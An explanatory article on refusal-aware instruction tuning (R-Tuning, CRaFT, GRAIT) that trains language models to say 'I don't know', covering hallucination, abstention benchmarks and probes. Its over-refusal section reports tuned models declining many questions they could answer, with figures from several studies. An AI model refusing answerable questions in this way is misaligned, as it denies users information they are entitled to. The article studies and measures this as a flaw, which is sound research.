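# Refusal-aware instruction tuning: teaching language models to say "I don't know", and how far the lesson carries

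## What does it mean for a language model to learn when not to answer?

Refusal-aware instruction tuning trains a large language model to decline questions that it would otherwise get wrong. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It will answer almost any question fluently, whether or not it has the facts. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. Abstention is when the model instead says "I don't know" or points out what is wrong with the question. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *R-Tuning*, using a model's own mistakes to decide which training questions should be paired with an expression of uncertainty.

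Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it acquires nearly all of its factual knowledge. Its parametric knowledge is what it can then recall from its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that define it), without documents in the prompt. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on questions and requests paired with good answers.

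### How an answer to every question can teach guessing

Language models already do some guessing before instruction tuning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised one cannot work it out. The paper also derives a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

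Ordinary instruction tuning can add to the problem because it supplies an answer to every question, including questions about facts that are not in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues argued that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess. For example, the reference answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County. If the model doesn't know that, training on this example gives it practice in naming a specific place without knowing the answer.

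Kang, Wallace and colleagues explained the mechanism in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) through the training loss, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces. On a familiar question, the network can lower the loss by connecting the question to its answer. On an unfamiliar one, it lacks that connection but can still lower the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The lowest loss it can reach this way comes from a "blind guess", the single distribution over responses, identical for every question, that minimizes total loss across the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that a tuned model would fall back on this distribution when a new question was unfamiliar enough.

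To test the prediction, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly across A to D; in another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions grew less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted toward an even spread across the four letters, and the second's toward B and C. A version with trivia questions shows why relabelling might help. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know" instead, the model's output moved toward "I don't know" as familiarity fell. Another model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its abstention did not vary with how unfamiliar the question was.

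The damage also depends on how long training lasts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of known and unknown facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, the source of the Benedict question. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 17 answers to each of ten differently built prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. After 50 passes over a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the original model had answered reliably. With early stopping, it answered 95.6% of them. Training briefly or leaving out the unknown facts therefore avoids most of the harm, but neither gives the model a way to decline to answer.

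Scoring also encourages models to guess. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than a blank. Most benchmarks work like this, and developers optimise for benchmarks. Kang and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining when they trained a model by reward instead of by example. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions; when abstaining scored 0, it abstained. With a score of 0 for abstaining, answering is the better choice only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%.

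### Reasons to abstain

A missing fact is only one reason why a question may deserve no direct answer. Six come up repeatedly in the research, each with its own sort of example:

- The fact is missing from this model's weights. "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" has a perfectly good answer, which other people and perhaps other models can give.
- The supplied passage lacks the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write over 50,000 questions of this kind to look like answerable ones. One of them asks what the University of Chicago holds every February, above a paragraph that mentions events in January and May.
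- The premise is false, as in "How many eyes does the sun have?", an example from *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023). "Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question, since it takes nothing for granted and the answer is no.
- The entity is invented. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?"
- The question is underspecified. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" fits more than one film, and adding "2006" settles it.
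- Nobody knows. "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" comes from a benchmark by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*.

Whether a fact is missing depends on the model, while the other reasons not to answer lie mostly in the question and apply to any model. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this difference in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. They fixed in advance which questions were ambiguous or lacked information, but counted a question as beyond a model only if that model had tried it and failed. They then asked 18 models to identify which sort of difficulty they faced. On knowledge questions, some models were much better at spotting defective questions than at recognising their own gaps. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 on the first and 29.0 on the second, and Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, scored 69.8 and 4.0. Others had much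 closer scores, such as GPT-4o with 78.2 and 66.6.

Some questions blur the line between a defect in the question and a gap in the model's knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues include stale questions, whose answers have changed since the model's training, so the defect depends on the training date. *PhantomBench* (2026) invents entities by recombining pieces of real names and discarding any result that appears in a web-scale collection of text. A question about an invented novel is defective for everyone, but a model that has never encountered some obscure real novel is presumably in much the same position as one asked about a fake.

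Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, study another kind of unanswerable question, one that breaks a formal rule, such as a request for cot(−540°), which is undefined. They separate these from questions with false premises and questions about passages that lack the answer, because each kind is unanswerable for a different reason and the answerable questions that can be built to match it also differ. Matched questions matter in any test because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions alone. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), 44.7% of the 8,220 test prompts are unanswerable, and the rest are included partly to detect over-refusal, meaning abstention on questions the model could have answered.

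### Abstention and safety refusal

A model may decline because it lacks a good answer or because answering would do harm, and the output can look the same. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, groups the two together. In its scheme, a system scores a question x and a draft answer y for answerability, a(x), the model's confidence, c(x, y), and agreement with human values, h(x, y). The system declines if any score falls below its threshold. The first two scores concern whether a correct, supported answer is available, while the third concerns whether the model should give it. It is clearer to reserve "abstention" for cases where the answer is lacking and to call a refusal on grounds of harm a "safety refusal".

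Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote matched prompts to contrast abstaining for lack of knowledge with refusing for safety. Their template "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" calls for abstention if the target is fictional and for a safety refusal if the target is real and the number private. A model could reply "I can't provide that" in either case. Anyone who measures abstention by counting such phrases may therefore conclude that a model has become better at recognizing its own limits when it has only become stricter about harm. Kirichenko and colleagues left safety prompts out of their benchmark because they wanted to measure uncertainty.

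### What can change between training and use

An in-domain test uses new questions from the same source or subjects as the training data. An out-of-domain test uses questions from other sources or subjects, and the experimenter chooses how different they are. Zhang and colleagues split the subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, into two halves, trained on one and used the other as an out-of-domain test, so the test covered new subjects in the same format. Separately, they trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 types of fact and held back 7 others. Learning unknown facts did a little over a third as much harm on the held-back types as on the types in the training data, so a habit of guessing, at least, can carry over to new subjects in a weaker form.

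Researchers most readily test changes in subject matter, but the kind of question can also change. For example, a model trained to decline questions about obscure birthdays may next be asked about the sun's eyes. The prompt can change when a user words a request differently or a company adds its own instructions. The model itself can change too, because developers often fine-tune it again for an unrelated purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, on questions that called for abstention.

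### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Tests cannot always show what a model has learned, so some researchers look inside the network while it runs. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token in each, so each list can be treated as a point in a 2,560-dimensional space.

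A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of the question or the answer, such as whether the question has an answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes on five models. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question from a standard test set, the probes ranked the pair correctly 97 to 99% of the time. The wording of the questions could account for much of this accuracy, because a classifier given only the words reached 87%. On false-premise questions from Reddit, where the wording is less of a clue, the probes scored 69 to 73%.

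A direction is a vector in the space of activations, usually the difference between two averages. Itai and colleagues took 64 pairs of questions, alike except for the feature that calls for abstention, and subtracted the mean activation of the answerable questions from the mean activation of the others. A steering vector is a direction that one adds to the activations while the model generates text:

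x′ = x + m · r

Here x is the original activation, r is the direction scaled to length one, and m sets the strength. The model's weights don't change. In Qwen3-4B, adding the vector at some of the middle layers made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model abstain less.

A signal that a probe can detect may still have no effect on the model's output. Du and Hu found that, before the models generated a word, a single direction in their activations separated impossible maths and code prompts from possible ones in all eleven models of the main experiment. Models still answered impossible prompts, for example by giving 0 as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined.

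### Recognition or habit?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their out-of-domain tests that declining to answer is a "meta-skill" that a model can carry from one task to another. In their survey, Wen and colleagues contrast this with the work of Feng and colleagues, who found that abstention tuning generalizes poorly across domains and models. Kang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with either view, because their test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

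Training might teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has some internal sign that recall has failed. That sign should be available for law as much as for geography, so the model would also decline questions it would otherwise get wrong in subjects where it was never trained to decline. But training might instead teach the model to associate "I don't know" with the topics and phrasings that happened to accompany it in the training set. On new material, the model would then decline the wrong questions, or more questions overall.

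## How does R-Tuning turn a model's own mistakes into training data?

What a model learns about abstaining depends on which training questions are labeled "I don't know" and how that label is worded. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, chooses which questions get the label by testing the model before training it. This requires only ordinary datasets of questions with reference answers, so nobody has to judge in advance which questions are hard.

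### Sorting the questions

Zhang and colleagues first had the model answer every training question once, with the temperature set to zero so that it always picked its most probable next token. They then compared each response with the reference answer. On open questions, a response counted as correct if the reference answer appeared in its first few tokens. On multiple-choice questions, they took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The questions the model got right went into the known set, and the rest went into the unknown set.

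ParaRel, a collection of simple facts about people, places and companies, includes the question "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?" If the model answers "Bulgaria", the question goes into the known set, and if it names any other country, the question goes into the unknown set. The same question may end up in a different set for another model, so the labels apply only to one model at one stage of its training.

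A single attempt is crude evidence of whether a model knows an answer. A model that knows nothing will still get a four-option question right a quarter of the time. OpenLLaMA-3B, the smallest model in the experiments, scored 21.22% on the in-domain MMLU questions, so its known set for MMLU must have consisted largely of lucky guesses. A model may also fail once on something it can sometimes recall. For their own version of R-Tuning in *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses to each question and marked it unknown only if none was correct. Under this far more lenient rule, a question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time would almost certainly count as known, whereas a single attempt would usually put it in the unknown set.

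Still, the split tracks measurable differences between the questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on the questions, which is roughly how unlikely the text is under the model. The known questions had lower perplexity in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. They also put each question to GPT-3.5 five times, and its answers varied less on the known set, again in 13 of 15. The GPT-3.5 result counts slightly against the idea that the split identifies gaps specific to one model. If an unrelated model is also less consistent on the unknown questions, the split partly reflects how hard or obscure the questions are.

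### Padding and replacement

Padding, the main version of the method, keeps the reference answer to every question. It then adds a fixed follow-up, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and ends with "I am sure" for the known set or "I am unsure" for the unknown set. If the model had said that Parvanov was a citizen of Romania, its training example would still give Bulgaria as the answer but end with "I am unsure".

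The replacement method, R-Tuning-R, leaves the known questions unchanged and replaces the answer to each unknown question with one of 16 stock expressions, such as "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate" or "It is impossible to know".

With replacement, the model gives either an answer or a disclaimer, so it does abstain. Replacement also avoids training the model to state facts it doesn't know, which was the problem with ordinary instruction tuning. But it discards the reference answers for the whole unknown set. On ParaRel that was probably about 60% of the reference answers for LLaMA-7B, which answered 38% of the in-domain test questions correctly before tuning. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding partly for this reason and partly because it gives both an answer and a degree of confidence, so a developer can decide afterwards how cautious to be. With padding, however, the model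 still trains on answers it didn't know and still writes out its guess, so it abstains only if someone withholds the answers marked "unsure".

Padding also means that the answer before the follow-up is always correct during training, so "I am unsure" never comes after a mistake. The model can learn to associate "unsure" with unfamiliar questions or answers, but it isn't trained to recognize that what it has just written is wrong.

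The stock expressions used in replacement cause a different problem, because several of them fit questions that nobody can answer better than questions that one model can't. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the tuned model responded "It is not known". When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, it responded that this was impossible to know. The reference answers are Miami and Paris. An ordinarily tuned model said New York and Lyon, so abstaining avoided two wrong cities, but the disclaimers are also false.

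Later researchers often use the name "R-Tuning" for replacement. Pan and colleagues use it this way, as does *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025). A score for "R-Tuning" in a later comparison may therefore not measure how well padding works.

### Training, and reading off confidence

Both versions use the standard cross-entropy loss for language models:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

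P is the probability the model assigns to the correct token tᵢ given all the tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens counted. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens in the answer, so the model uses the question as context but is not trained to reproduce it.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, a different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), re-ran the padding recipe on newer models and described the training target in more detail. Their loss covered the reference answer, the follow-up question, the "sure" or "unsure" ending and the end-of-response marker. The follow-up question is the same in every example, so a model should soon predict it almost perfectly, which leaves the answer and the final word to learn.

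The original experiments used one pass over the data, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and four examples per batch. The short training probably helps padding in particular, because Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did harm mostly when training ran longer.

At test time, the padded model writes its answer first. The tester then appends the follow-up question and the words "I am", and reads the model's probabilities for the next word. Zhang and colleagues took a weighted average of the model's confidence in its answer and the probability it gave to "sure". With equal weights, an answer with a confidence of 0.6 and a "sure" probability of 0.8 would score 0.7.

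### Average precision

A graded score calls for a measure that uses the grades. Zhang and colleagues ranked all of a model's answers from most to least confident and calculated the average precision. Precision, at any point in the ranking, is the share of answers so far that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct answers that have appeared by then. In the standard form, which scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* implements, average precision is

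AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

so each rise in recall counts in proportion to the precision at that point. Suppose a model gives four answers, three of them correct. If the wrong one comes third in the ranking, the precision at the three correct answers is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. If the wrong answer comes first, those precisions drop to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.64.

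Average precision rewards accuracy as well as good ranking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists this as a drawback, because even a random ranking scores higher when more of the items are positive. The expected score of a random ranking equals the share of positives, as a short simulation in *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, confirms. A model that answers 64% of questions correctly would thus score about 64 out of 100 even if it ranked its answers at random. When average precision rises after tuning, the model may be better at judging its answers, or it may just have more correct ones.

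### Results on familiar subjects

The experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which were small models even in 2023 and are now of historical interest. The comparison between ways of training them is still useful. Zhang and colleagues had 5,575 training questions and 5,584 in-domain test questions for ParaRel, and 2,448 and 2,439 for MMLU.

Padding barely changed in-domain average precision in most cases. On ParaRel, LLaMA-7B scored 93.64 with padding and 93.32 with ordinary tuning on the same questions, and the other two models gained less than half a point. On MMLU, the 3B and 7B models gained less than one point, but LLaMA-13B scored 68.87 with padding and 51.93 with ordinary tuning. The ordinarily tuned 13B model also did worse than the ordinarily tuned 7B model, which scored 58.16. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary tuning can make a model's confidence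 less reliable. That is possible, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one dataset.

They also trained each model on a mixture of ParaRel, MMLU and three datasets that supply documents with the question. Padding beat ordinary tuning in 9 of the 15 in-domain comparisons. The steadiest gains came on HotpotQA, where LLaMA-7B rose from 41.92 to 57.57, and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. The same model lost about ten points on both MMLU and WiCE, another claim-checking dataset, and its average over the five datasets barely changed. HotpotQA and FEVER include the relevant text in the prompt, so the best results reflect how well a model judges its reading of a passage more than how well it judges its memory.

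Replacement doesn't allow ranking, so its results need two numbers, the accuracy on the questions the model answered and the answer rate. Multiplying them gives the share of all questions the model answered correctly, which can be compared with the accuracy of an ordinarily tuned model that answers everything.

| In-domain test | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct, of all questions | Correct after ordinary tuning |
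|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.65% | 82.79% | 37.0% | 60.58% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 44.11% | 85.95% | 37.9% | 63.72% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 44.00% | 87.06% | 38.3% | 66.53% |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 5.79% | 21.99% | 1.3% | 21.12% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 9.56% | 46.35% | 4.4% | 33.25% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 42.52% | 57.47% | 24.4% | 42.97% |

Out of every 100 ParaRel questions, LLaMA-7B after replacement answered about 38 correctly and 6 wrongly, and abstained on 56. After ordinary tuning it answered 64 correctly and 36 wrongly, so replacement gave up 26 correct answers to avoid 30 errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious an error is. The abstention was far from random, since withholding 56 of the ordinarily tuned model's answers at random would have left about 28 correct and 16 wrong.

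Zhang and colleagues also tested the untuned LLaMA-7B on the questions that the tuned model chose to answer. It got 72.23% of them right, compared with 37.79% of all the questions, which implies that it got only about 11% of the declined questions right. So within these subjects, the tuned model was sorting unseen questions by whether the original model could answer them.

After replacement, however, LLaMA-7B answered almost exactly the same share of questions correctly as it had before any tuning, while ordinary tuning raised the share to 64%. Some of that rise may come from practice with the expected answer format, and some from better guesses. Either way, the unknown set probably included many questions that the model would have answered correctly after a little ordinary training, and replacement labelled them "I don't know".

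On MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B answered about one question in seventeen and did no better than chance on those. Its known set was mostly lucky guesses, so it had little to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise to recover the discarded answers. They first trained with replacement on half the data. For each remaining question, they calculated one loss for the reference answer and another for the expression of not knowing, and trained on whichever was smaller. On in-domain ParaRel questions, LLaMA-13B's accuracy and answer rate both improved, to 88.00% and 48.33%. OpenLLaMA-3B's accuracy rose from 82.79% with plain replacement to 91.83%, but it answered only 26.52% of the questions, and its share of correct answers among all questions fell from 37% to 24%.

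### R-Tuning-U: sorting by disagreement

A model's uncertainty can also show in how much its answers vary. For R-Tuning-U, the "unsupervised" variant, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each training question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, high enough for the responses to differ. They then calculated the entropy of the answers:

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the fraction of the ten responses that gave answer j. Suppose the model says "Bulgaria" seven times, "Romania" twice and "Serbia" once. The entropy is

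u = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten responses are the same, the only fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten different answers give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. Zhang and colleagues marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure" and the other half "sure", and kept the reference answers as in ordinary padding.

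The sorting step no longer needs reference answers. If the method were combined with replacement, the unknown set would not need them at all, but Zhang and colleagues left that for future work. In-domain average precision on ParaRel was slightly higher than with the supervised split, at 94.39 versus 93.64 for LLaMA-7B and 95.39 versus 94.44 for LLaMA-13B.

However, entropy measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0, so the question goes into the "sure" half. The halfway cut is also arbitrary, since it marks 50% of the questions as "unsure" regardless of whether the model knows a tenth of them or nine tenths. Entropy also depends on which answers are treated as the same. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses ten samples per question to set training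 targets. It has GPT-4.1 group short answers by meaning, because exact matching would count two phrasings of one answer as a disagreement.

The same kind of sampling can supply finer labels than "sure" and "unsure". *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) turns the sampled frequencies into calibrated probabilities, translates those into words and trains the model to state them with its answer.

### Does learning uncertainty beat sampling for it?

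If ten samples can reveal a model's uncertainty, sampling when a user asks a question could replace the special training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ordinarily tuned models. Each model answered a test question ten times. Its most common answer became its response, and the fraction of samples that agreed became its confidence. For the seven-two-one split above, the response would be "Bulgaria" with a confidence of 0.7.

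R-Tuning had the higher average precision in every in-domain comparison. For LLaMA-7B, it scored 93.64 against 87.92 on ParaRel and 59.05 against 48.34 on MMLU. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected uncertainty measured directly on the test question to be more accurate than uncertainty learned from other questions. They hypothesized, but did not test, that learning to predict the final "sure" or "unsure" makes a model adjust its internal activations, and that this may also help it answer easy questions.

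Much of R-Tuning's lead on ParaRel seems to come from a weak baseline, which ranked an ordinarily tuned LLaMA-7B's answers by agreement among ten samples. Ranking the same model's answers by the probability of a single answer raised its score to 93.32, almost level with R-Tuning. Sampling made the ranking worse because the agreement score has only ten possible values and can't order the many questions on which all ten samples agree.

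Accuracy may also account for part of the gap. LLaMA-7B after R-Tuning-U answered 41.86% of the in-domain MMLU questions correctly, compared with 34.65% for majority voting with the ordinarily tuned model. R-Tuning-U was also better calibrated on ParaRel, where its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.057, compared with 0.250 for the sampled score.

The 2026 re-run by Zhang, Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. They applied padding to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of factual questions and treated "unsure" as abstention. For comparison, they sampled ten answers per question from each untuned model, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy. They then let the untuned model answer only the questions where its samples agreed most, matching the tuned model's answer rate. On average, 28.98% of the R-Tuned models'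 answers were wrong, compared with 23.61% for sampling, which had the lower error rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Differences between the recipes could have affected the results. The re-run used four passes over the data instead of one, which gives a padded model more exposure to facts it doesn't know. It also grouped answers by meaning, which uses the samples better than counting the largest block. But because the finding reverses with a stronger sampling method and newer models, it can't support a general claim that learned uncertainty is superior.

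Learning still takes less computation than sampling, which needs ten extra responses for every question a user asks, and it may work nearly as well. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small separate models to predict, from the question alone, how widely a language model's sampled answers would spread. On TriviaQA and MMLU, those predictions flagged likely hallucinations about as well as sampling did.

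## Why do tuned models refuse questions they could answer, and how do CRaFT and GRAIT respond?

Training a model to say "I don't know" usually makes it withhold some correct answers too. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this over-refusal. They sampled ten answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. The model knew 45.05% of the test questions by this standard. They then relabeled the unknown training questions with a fixed admission of not knowing and fine-tuned the model. The tuned model answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. It declined about 84% of the unknown questions, but also about 43% of the known ones.

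Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite this result as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. But the first figure is the share of questions in the known set, which excludes questions the model gets right eight or nine times in ten, and it would usually answer those correctly too. When they tested the same untuned model on TriviaQA with their own prompt, its accuracy was 54.0%, so the true loss was probably nearer 25 points than 16.

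Newer models show a similar drop in correct answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) relabeled Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, trained models on it, and tested them on other questions from the same source. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.7% correct to 24.8%. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 23.0% to 9.3% and abstained on 87.4% of the questions.

Over-refusal depends partly on how many training questions carry the "I don't know" label. When Cheng and colleagues required more of the ten samples to be right, more questions got the label and the tuned model abstained more. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. This raised the share of correct answers to 39.30%, but correct abstentions fell from 46.19% to 38.59% of the test set. The change mainly made the model answer more often.

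### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues looked for further causes in the training data. They call one of these a static conflict, in which two questions produce nearly the same activations, but one keeps its answer and the other is labeled "I don't know". For example, a model might know where one minor politician was born but not where one of his colleagues was. Training then teaches the model to answer one question and abstain on a very similar one, and it may end up abstaining on both.

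To count such conflicts, they recorded each question's activations in the last layer and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The Conflict Rate for Similar Samples (CRSS) is the share of unknown questions that have a very similar known question:

CRSS = (number of unknown questions i with maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > t) / (number of unknown questions)

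Here rᵢ is the activation vector of an unknown question, rⱼ that of a known one, and t the similarity threshold. Suppose the closest known neighbors of four unknown questions have similarities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. Two of the four exceed a threshold of 0.97, so the conflict rate is 50%. Zhu, Ma and colleagues used that threshold and found many conflicts in several combinations of model and dataset. However, a cosine similarity of 0.97 doesn't guarantee that two questions are nearly identical. All the multiple-choice prompts share the same wording around the question, which probably makes their activations more similar.

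To fix this, they consider the model's certainty as well as its correctness. They argue that correctness can change abruptly between similar activations, whereas certainty changes gradually. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.49, 0.47, 0.02 and 0.02, and the first option is right. A slight change in the activations could swap the first two probabilities, which would make the model's top answer wrong but leave the entropy of the four probabilities at 0.86.

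The jump comes from taking the top answer, or from applying a cutoff that divides "known" from "unknown". A cutoff on certainty would create a jump too. The paper's appendix instead attributes the jump to discontinuities in the softmax, the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities, but the softmax is continuous. In the example, the probability of the right option only moves from 0.49 to 0.47. Certainty helps because one can rank questions by it, train on the two extremes and discard the middle. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) does this more directly by training a probe to separate known from unknown questions, then fine-tuning only on the questions farthest from the probe's boundary.

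### Questions that become answerable during training

A model's answers change during training, but the labels are based only on which questions it answered correctly beforehand. If the model becomes able to answer a question partway through, the training data still pairs that question with "I don't know". Zhu, Ma and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict.

To see how often this might happen, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly with near certainty, a step they call rehearsal training. The model learns almost no new facts from these questions, so any improvement elsewhere should come from better use of what it already knows. Before the rehearsal, the model gave the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 of 14,042 questions. Afterwards, that probability had risen on 3,571 of those 5,175 questions, or 69%.

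The 69% is less impressive than it sounds because it counts any rise, even from 0.10 to 0.11. If the changes were random, about half the questions would improve. On TriviaQA, only 12% of the initially weak questions improved after a rehearsal of the same size. Some of those gains must be noise, because each question's score is the share of ten sampled answers that are right. A question with a true success rate of 10% would appear to improve about a third of the time just from drawing ten more samples.

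The R-Tuning experiments are better evidence for dynamic conflict, because ordinary tuning enabled LLaMA-7B to answer many of the ParaRel questions it had missed. According to *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgment of what it knows can also go out of date when new training changes which questions the model can answer. Its remedy is to save several versions of the model during the update, check which questions each version can answer, and train the judgment on all of those results.

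### How CRaFT chooses its training questions

CRaFT, short for Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning, tries to remove both kinds of conflict before the main training begins. It has five steps:

1. Measure the model's correctness μ and certainty σ on every training question. In multiple choice, μ is the probability of the right option and σ is the negative of the entropy over the four options. On open questions, the model gives ten answers. Then μ is the share that match the reference answer, and σ is the average similarity between pairs of answers, according to a separate model that compares sentences.
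2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions with the highest scores, then measure again. The change in correctness is Δμ = μ(after) − μ(before).
3. Treat questions with μ at or above a cutoff as known. Among the others, discard those whose correctness is rising and treat the rest as unknown.
4. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.
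5. Replace the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", and fine-tune the original model on the result.

The printed algorithm is stricter at the third step, keeping an unknown question only if the model's correctness on it fell. For open-ended questions, this would exclude every question the model got wrong ten times out of ten, because a score of zero can't fall. A diagram in the paper discards only the questions on which correctness rose, which makes more sense.

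The fourth step has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. The answer is wrong but the model's certainty is high, so the question ranks last among the unknown ones and CRaFT will probably drop it. The training data therefore includes few examples of abstaining on questions where the model would have made a confident mistake.

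### GRAIT: choosing questions by their gradients

Several of the same researchers tried another approach the next year. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, selected and weighted the unknown questions by their gradients. (The name stands for Gradient-driven Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning.) A gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each of the model's weights, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. If two examples have similar gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one will also lower it on the other. For a small step,

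L(u; θ′) ≈ L(u; θ) − η ⟨∇L(o; θ), ∇L(u; θ)⟩

Here o is the training example, u is another example, θ and θ′ are the weights before and after a step on o, and η is the learning rate. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The subtracted term is the influence of o on u. A positive influence means that training on o also helps with u.

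GRAIT applies this to the response "I don't know". Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on that response to question x. Let U be the average of these gradients over the unknown questions, and K their average over the known questions. The first score is the refusal influence:

I_ref(x) = ⟨g(x), U⟩

It estimates how much training on x would teach the model to abstain on unknown questions in general. GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest scores. The second score, the stable influence, subtracts the unwanted effect on known questions:

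I_sta(x) = ⟨g(x), U − K⟩

This score sets how much each selected question counts in training:

w(x) = exp(I_sta(x)/τ) / (average of exp(I_sta/τ) over the selected unknown questions)

GRAIT multiplies the loss on each selected unknown question by w(x) and gives known questions a weight of 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.05 because the influence scores were small.

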